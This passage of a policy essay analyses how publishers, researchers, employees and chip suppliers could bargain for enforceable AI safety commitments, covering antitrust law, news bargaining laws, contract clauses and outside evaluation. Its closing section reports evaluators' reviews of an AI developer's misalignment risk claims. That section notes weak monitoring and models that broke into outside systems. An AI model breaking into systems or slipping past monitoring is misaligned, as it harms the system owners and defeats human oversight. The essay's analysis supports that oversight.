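Developers would start by signing deals with the publishers whose text they most want. OpenAI made separate deals with the Associated Press and Axel Springer in 2023, and with the *Financial Times* and News Corp in 2024. Meta has AI licences with Reuters, News Corp, Fox News, Newsmax and *Le Monde*, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026). Even the *New York Times*, which had sued OpenAI, licensed its work to Amazon in 2025. The *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* already had deals with OpenAI when they helped to found SPUR.

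These deals show that large publishers will sell separately if offered enough money, and that a developer can get a lot of current news without negotiating with the whole industry. They don't show developers breaking up a refusal over safety, because publishers had not organised one.

Publishers could prevent such deals by giving a collective an exclusive mandate, but American competition law makes that risky.

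### What American law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, including price-fixing, as illegal without asking whether they did any harm.

The leading case on joint refusals is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1990 decision in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn*. It concerned private lawyers in Washington, D.C., whom the courts appointed to defend people too poor to pay. More than 1,200 lawyers had registered for this work, but only about 100 did it regularly, according to Quimbee's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*. They agreed to take no more cases until the city raised their pay. The refusal severely disrupted the criminal courts and the city gave in, according to the Court. The Federal Trade Commission then filed a complaint against the lawyers'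 association and four of its officers.

The refusal succeeded completely, as Olson would have expected from a group of that size, but it was illegal. An appeals court had thought the boycott's political message deserved some protection as free speech. US Department of Justice lawyers argued that price-fixing is still illegal when it is used to lobby the government, and the Supreme Court agreed. The Court also held that the ban applies even if the competitors are too weak to control prices. Three justices dissented in part.

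The U.S. Supreme Court had protected a different boycott eight years earlier, in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982). In 1966 several hundred Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, met at the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and launched a boycott of white merchants to press a long list of demands for equality and racial justice. Mississippi's highest court ruled the whole boycott unlawful, partly because some supporters used violence or threats. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, holding that the First Amendment protects a boycott's nonviolent elements.

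The lawyers were competing sellers who wanted more money, unlike the Claiborne boycotters, customers who wanted equal treatment. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*, free speech did not cover a boycott meant to increase the lawyers' profits.

Publishers who jointly refused to license their work until a developer accepted outside testing would fall somewhere between the two, because they would be competing sellers but would not be asking for money. Two older rulings suggest that good motives might not protect them. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order against dress designers who jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. That boycott closely resembles one by publishers against a developer that copied their articles. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's defence that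 its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

Unions have an exemption from antitrust law that independent sellers lack. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that hatmakers could be personally liable for a boycott their union had organised. Congress largely removed this threat for employees with laws in 1914 and 1932. Hollywood's writers could strike in 2023 because they were employees, but most novelists are independent sellers, and so are specialists who train models as contractors. If those specialists jointly refused work until their rates rose, their boycott would closely resemble the one by Washington lawyers that the Supreme Court ruled was illegal price-fixing in 1990.

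This also limits what other groups can learn from the writers, who added AI terms to a dispute over pay. A union can safely combine demands about pay and AI, but publishers who demanded higher fees as well as testing would weaken their best legal defence.

The five methods probably fall as follows under American law, although the leading cases are about lawyers, shops and dress designers, so a court could see AI differently:

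- Users who join a data strike resemble the Claiborne boycotters and have little to fear. Publishers can each decide to block a crawler, but an agreement between them to do so is risky.
- Collective licences can be lawful even though they set a joint price. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to condemn the blanket licences of ASCAP and BMI automatically, partly because songwriters could still sell their own licences.
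- Researcher boycotts are probably safe if the researchers want a change in conduct. A joint refusal to consult for less than a certain fee would not be.
- Employees have the strongest protection for a joint talent refusal, particularly in a dispute about their own working conditions.
- A single supplier can usually set its own conditions. An agreement between Amazon, Google and Microsoft to impose the same condition would be dangerous, especially as Google competes with the developers it supplies.

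The 1979 ruling favours licences that leave members free to sell separately, but that freedom lets developers make side deals. A cascade also carries less legal risk than an assurance contract. A publisher that sees others blocking a crawler and decides to do the same has not made an agreement, whereas 600 publishers who sign a promise not to sell have created written evidence of one.

### News bargaining laws in Australia and Canada

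Governments can solve the legal problem by permitting joint bargaining, and two have done so for news. Australia's bargaining code, which took effect in March 2021, lets the government designate a digital platform and so require it to bargain with news businesses over payment. The government has never designated one, but the competition regulator (ACCC) reports in *News media bargaining code* that the threat of designation was enough to make platforms bargain. A government review counted more than 30 agreements between news businesses and Google or Meta that were highly unlikely to have been made without the code.

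Because no platform was designated, publishers still needed permission to negotiate together. The News Media Association's *ACCC Grants Interim Authorisation For Regional Publishers To Negotiate Collectively* reported the regulator's warning that regional newspapers would risk breaking competition law without it. The regulator gave permission to those newspapers and later to commercial radio stations. It also published notices allowing 23 small publishers to bargain jointly.

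Canada's *Online News Act* (2023) lets news businesses bargain with platforms as a group and exempts this joint bargaining from two sections of Canadian competition law. If a group starts negotiations, the platform has to take part. If they can't agree on money, arbitrators choose between their final offers.

Meta avoided Canada's Online News Act by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there in 2023. Media in Canada's *Online News Act passes, but issues remain for both outlets and platforms* had explained that the Act would not cover a platform without news. Google kept news and agreed to pay C$100 million a year in return for an exemption. In the bargaining model, S was close to V for Meta because its platforms could run without news, but Google's search engine would have been much worse without it.

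Some publishers may have lost money overall. *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (Geist, 2026), which is critical of the policy, cites an auditor's report in which some recipients of Google's money said they had earned more before news disappeared from social media.

Meta may yet bring back news on its own terms. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) describes a proposed exemption that was reportedly close before trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. Under the proposal, Meta would restore news, seek commercial deals with publishers and pay for two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money. The report rests on one unnamed official, and the minister would not discuss the proposal. MediaPolicy.ca expects Meta would choose which publishers to license for its AI products and mostly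 dictate the price. *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter from the Canadian union Unifor, urges the government to reject any deal that brings in less than Google pays.

Meta can no longer avoid paying in Australia by dropping news. A law passed in August 2026 charges large platforms 2.5% of their Australian advertising revenue whether or not they carry news, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*. Platforms can reduce or cancel the charge by making deals with at least eight news businesses. A deal with a large publisher counts toward the reduction at 150% of its value, and a deal with a smaller one at 200%.

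A platform with A$1 billion in local advertising revenue would owe a levy of A$25 million. It could cancel the levy by paying eight large publishers about A$2.1 million each, or A$16.7 million in total, so dealing is cheaper than refusing. No single deal can offset more than a quarter of the levy, so the platform can't cancel it by settling with one big publisher. In the model, the levy lowers S because doing without news no longer saves the platform any money.

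Neither country's law would help people who want safety commitments from an AI developer. Australia's new levy does not cover AI platforms (AdNews, *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'*, 2026). In Canada, a parliamentary committee has recommended that the government consider updating the Act for AI. But the Act, as published by the Government of Canada, protects joint bargaining only over making news available on a platform. Publishers who bargained jointly for outside testing of a model would probably lose that protection unless legislators wrote a broader exemption.

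### Which groups are best placed

The five groups differ a great deal in how easily they could organise:

| Group | Size | Ease of communication | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data strikers | Thousands of publishers, or millions of users | Poor, except among large publishers | Small for most users; large for a publisher with a licence offer |
| Members of a licensing collective | Usually thousands | Good, through the collective's staff | Lost licence fees |
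| Academic researchers | Hundreds or thousands in a field | Good, through conferences and professional societies | Low for most professors; higher for students who need jobs or computing power |
| Developers' employees | Around a thousand at some developers, with far fewer in key teams | Very good, though managers may be watching | Salary and shares, unless a rival offers a job |
| Suppliers | A handful at each stage of the supply chain | Easy in practice, but legally dangerous | Up to billions of dollars in sales |

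Users are the hardest group to organise, and they can't see in a chat app how many others have left. Licensing collectives have solved most of the practical problems of acting together, but their members joined to earn money. Academics can organise quickly and lose little by refusing, which also means that a developer may not miss them.

Suppliers hardly need to organise, because one of them might fit Olson's exception of a member that gains enough to act alone. If outside testing lowered the chance of Anthropic's collapse by one percentage point, Amazon's $238.7 billion stake would gain about $2.4 billion in expected value. Amazon could then justify paying for the testing itself, without an agreement with any competitor. Its managers would have to believe that the risk was real and that testing would reduce it.

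Employees have the best combination of small numbers, frequent contact and legal protection. A key team of 50 people can meet in one room, and each member knows the others will notice who keeps working. Their main weakness is that the developer also knows who they are and can afford to make each of them a very good offer.

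## Whether leverage can secure lasting safety commitments

If a group of employees or publishers holds together and the developer gives in, they end their refusal by going back to work or handing over their text. In return, they get a promise that the developer must keep for years, in a business where delay is expensive.

### What makes a promise enforceable

An enforceable promise defines the conduct it requires. Someone other than the company can observe that conduct. A trigger, such as a missed date, settles when the company has broken its word, and a remedy then makes the company worse off. Finally, some party has both the legal standing to use the remedy and the will to do so. A licence fee passes all these tests easily, but a typical safety promise struggles with each of them:

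| Requirement | A fee of $1 million due on 1 March | A promise to test models thoroughly before release |
|---|---|---|
| Defined conduct | Paying $1 million | "Thoroughly" could mean a day or a year |
| Observer | The publisher, which can check its bank account | Mostly the developer's own staff |
| Trigger | No money by 2 March | Unclear, unless both sides agree what a release is |
| Remedy | The money, plus interest | Very little, because the publisher has lost nothing it can prove |
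| Party with standing and will | The publisher, which wants its money | The publisher, which may not care enough to sue |

Companies argue about what counts as a release. In March 2025 Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the release "experimental". Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking a commitment it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

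A broken safety promise can also stay hidden for a long time. Anthropic runs programs called classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The public learned of this in August 2026, from Anthropic's own risk report.

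Safety promises are hard to enforce through damages because courts normally compensate claimants only for their own loss. If a developer skips a test, the harm falls on the public, and the publisher that negotiated the promise can show almost no loss. The contract therefore has to specify a remedy that doesn't depend on proving loss. It can also give the right to enforce the promise to an outsider who cares more about safety than the publisher does. English law has allowed contracts to give outsiders this right since 1999, and American courts let outsiders enforce a contract if the parties meant them to benefit from it.

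### A sample clause

A cloud company could include a term like this in a contract to rent out chips:

> The Developer will not let more than 500 people, including its own staff, use a new model until the Laboratory has had full access to it for 30 days and has published its findings. A model is new if the Developer has trained it for more than seven days since the Laboratory last tested it. If the Developer breaks this term, the Supplier will suspend one fifth of the Developer's capacity within 14 days and restore it when the Laboratory publishes its findings. The Laboratory may enforce this clause against either party.

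The clause defines the conduct fairly well. It counts users rather than computing operations because better algorithms let developers build more capable models with less computing power. It covers the developer's own staff because a model can do harm inside a company before any customer sees it. But a developer could get around the clause by training a model for six days on more chips, and its lawyers would point out that the Laboratory could block a release forever by never publishing. Giving the Laboratory a deadline to publish would solve the second problem.

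Observation is the weakest part. The cloud company can see that its chips are busy but not which model they are running, and the Laboratory can test only the models it knows about. The Laboratory would need some right to inspect the developer's internal records.

The trigger is simple because it depends only on whether the findings are public, so nobody has to decide whether the model is safe. But the Laboratory could publish a damning report and the developer could still release the model the next day. This is an accountability commitment, and it would reduce danger only if customers, regulators or employees acted on the findings.

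Whether the remedy deters the developer depends on its size and on how likely the supplier is to use it. Let g be what the developer gains by breaking the clause, L what the suspension would cost it, and q the chance that the supplier carries it out. Keeping the promise pays when

g < q × L.

If releasing a model a month early is worth $400 million to a developer and a suspension would cost it $600 million, a 90% chance of suspension is enough to deter the early release, because the expected cost is $540 million. At a 50% chance, the expected cost falls to $300 million, which is less than the developer gains by releasing early.

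The supplier's willingness to suspend capacity therefore matters as much as the penalty itself, and the supplier has good reason to hesitate. On a contract worth $1 billion a month, suspending a fifth of the capacity would cost it up to $200 million a month unless it found another customer. This is why the clause reads "will" instead of "may", and why the Laboratory can take the supplier to court too.

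A deposit would avoid much of this difficulty. The developer could place $500 million with a neutral bank, which would pay it to a charity if the developer broke the clause. Enforcement would cost the supplier nothing, and a developer that kept its word would lose only the return on the money, which is $25 million a year at 5%. However, a court might treat the forfeit as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. English courts have been more flexible about such terms since 2015, if the sum protects a legitimate interest and isn't out of all proportion to it. American courts generally want a reasonable estimate of the claimant's loss, which is hard to give when the loss falls on everyone else.

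### When the supplier has little left to withhold

A developer has the most reason to make promises before it receives an input. Suppose publishers license an archive worth $50 million to a developer in return for a promise of outside testing, which costs the developer $10 million a year. By the second year, the developer has trained its model on the archive, and the publishers can withhold only new articles, worth perhaps $4 million a year. Breaking the promise would then save the developer a net $6 million a year.

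The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar shift in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) and called it the obsolescing bargain. A mining company can demand good terms before it digs a mine, but afterwards the host government can change them because the company can't move the mine. A publisher that has handed over its archive is in the mining company's position.

Delivering the archive in five yearly parts worth $10 million each would put $14 million at stake each year instead of $4 million, which is enough to protect the promise. It would stop being enough after the last delivery. Inputs that a developer needs continually don't have this problem, or have it less:

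| Input | What the supplier can still withhold a year later |
|---|---|
| Archive of old text | Almost nothing |
| News | The coming year's reporting, which matters mainly for search products |
| Experts' grading and test questions | Work on the next model |
| Research labour | Future research, except what AI can do by then |
| Rented computing power | All of it, including what the developer needs to run existing models |
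| Planning permission | Nothing, unless the permit needs renewal |

Compute gives the most lasting leverage because it is the only input here whose withdrawal can stop a developer from using a model it has already trained. But Anthropic's large cloud contracts give suppliers few disclosed rights to leave, so a supplier would need to secure such a right before signing.

Towns usually give up their leverage in a single vote, but they could keep it by issuing short permits. If a council issued a data centre's water permit for two years at a time, it would have more leverage after construction than before, because the developer would have spent billions on a building it can't move. The council would need legal authority for any safety condition, and a developer that foresaw the risk might build elsewhere.

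People with only a one-time input to offer can ask for something the developer does once and can't easily undo, such as releasing former employees from promises not to criticise the company, as OpenAI did in 2024, or publishing last year's test results. If the developer acts before the supplier delivers, nobody has to enforce the deal afterwards.

### Deleting a model as a remedy

Forcing developers to delete trained models would restore some of the power that data suppliers lose when training ends. American regulators call this algorithmic disgorgement, and the Federal Trade Commission has used it several times. In 2021 it made a facial recognition company delete models, and in 2022 it made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built with data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

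Those were small models, and a government agency brought the cases. A publisher would probably have to rely on copyright law, which lets American courts order the destruction of infringing copies. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked for the destruction of GPT models that incorporated its work. To grant the request, a court would have to find that the training was unlawful and that the model itself counts as a copy.

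European courts have disagreed on whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the photographs used in training. A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI, treating lyrics memorised by a model as copies inside it.

Delay is a bigger weakness. Suppose a hypothetical model would earn $8 billion in its first year on sale, $2 billion in its second and $200 million in its third. A court order to delete it would cost the developer $10.2 billion on the first day, but only $200 million after two years. By then the developer may also have used the model's output to train a successor, so an effective order would have to cover successors too. Judges will be reluctant to issue such a broad order when millions of people depend on the product.

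A data licence could require the developer to delete the model trained on the data if it broke a safety term, which would avoid the argument about copyright. But a developer would hardly risk losing a model worth billions for a dataset worth millions. It might accept such a term for a specialised model, such as one that a hospital group helped train on its records.

### Licences that restrict harmful uses

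Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) allow people to copy and modify a model but forbid listed uses, such as giving medical advice without a professional, and require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same limits. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (Daniel McDuff and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories had such licences by the end of 2023.

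Licences with use restrictions are much easier to find than cases of anyone enforcing them. An American appeals court held in 2008, in a dispute over model-railway software, that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright, so courts may well enforce use restrictions. But the licensor must first discover the forbidden use, identify the user and pay for a lawsuit that will bring in little money.

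Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence. Reuters found this in papers the researchers had published; secret use might have gone undetected. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no means of taking the model back. Within days it also announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Meta could waive its own prohibition, and nobody else had a right to object.

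A publisher's restriction on how its text is used would be even harder to enforce, because the publisher would first have to prove which model had learned from the text. Use restrictions work better when the licensor runs the service. In 2025, for example, Microsoft was able to disable an Israeli military unit's services because the unit was using Microsoft's computers.

### How voluntary promises have fared

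Google's 2018 pledge on weapons came after the protest against Project Maven and lasted almost seven years. The company ended it in February 2025 by removing from its principles a list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. The pledge was fairly clear about what it prohibited, but Google had made it to nobody in particular, so the company could withdraw it without anyone's consent.

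In July 2023 OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research over four years, with the aim of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it never received anything near the promised share.

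OpenAI's commitment was weakly worded even before the company failed to deliver. It didn't specify how much the team would get each year, and "secured so far" fixed the total even as OpenAI's capacity grew. By Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's rented sites, a fifth of the capacity at the end of 2023 was 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the capacity two years later. Outsiders couldn't check the allocation, and the researchers who could see the shortage had no remedy except resigning.

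Developers' safety frameworks are more detailed, but the companies can revise them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, dropped the company's commitments to slow or stop unilaterally when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. By August the company had also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

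Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the dropped commitments in a public list of criticisms of Anthropic. Calvin also objected to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he considers weaker and which has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. California's 2025 law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If Calvin is right, Anthropic promised less in the document that the state can enforce. The law also lets developers change their frameworks if they publish their reasons.

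Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility. His argument has some merit, because a rule written in 2023 may require the wrong test in 2026, and a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. He also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic commercially, such as delaying its Mythos model. The company kept its two restrictions when the Pentagon threatened it. Some developers do keep expensive promises, but outsiders can only guess which promises will be kept.

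A contract can allow flexibility without letting one side rewrite it at will. For example, a developer could be allowed to replace a test if the outside laboratory agreed that the new one was at least as demanding. Similarly, while the Hollywood writers' contract was in force, the studios needed the union's agreement to change its limits on AI.

### What outside evaluators found at Anthropic

Developers made more progress in 2026 on letting outsiders observe what they do than on any of the other four requirements. METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe.

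In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

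Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that were left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

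Access to internal documents therefore revealed something about the company's conduct that the public could not have learned from the published report. It could not show whether the models were safe, because nobody has a reliable test for that. And if the risk is low mainly because the models have limited ability, each more capable model makes the verdict out of date. Anyone bargaining for outside review should ask for it to be ongoing, since a single favourable report may be of little use a year later.

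METR had been similarly critical in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from models automating research was very low. It found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one (METR, 2026). METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

Preparing to share records can expose a problem. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff assembling material for METR found transcripts the scan had missed, and that these contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

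On 15 October Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов's Ukrainian account of the terms, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), reports that six researchers get company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up its right to veto what they publish, but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

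More access did not produce more public evidence the following month. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looks broader than the terms it had announced. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

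METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a safety commitment took effect at exactly 2, whether it applied could depend heavily on who measured the speedup.

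Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to prove or disprove, so talk of verifying them is premature. She would rather have evaluators publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the evaluators. This suggests that people with leverage would do better to ask for specific records, such as the number of times monitoring failed, than for a general assurance that a model is safe.

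The harshest criticism, made in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), is that METR is not a meaningful check at all. METR has about 35 employees, some with close social ties to people at AI companies. It refuses developers' money but accepts free use of their models. Above all, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings counts against the idea that it is too friendly to be useful, but it doesn't answer the objection about power, because METR can only observe and publish.

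Nobody had to withhold anything for METR to gain access to Anthropic, but leverage could help it keep that access. The next time Anthropic needs more chips, a cloud supplier could make continued access for outside evaluators a condition of supplying them, and write the redaction rules into the contract. Anthropic would give up little by agreeing while it still wants the evaluators there, so that would be a good time to ask. The contract could address Gyges's concern about independence by giving the choice of evaluator to someone other than Anthropic or a supplier that owns shares in it.
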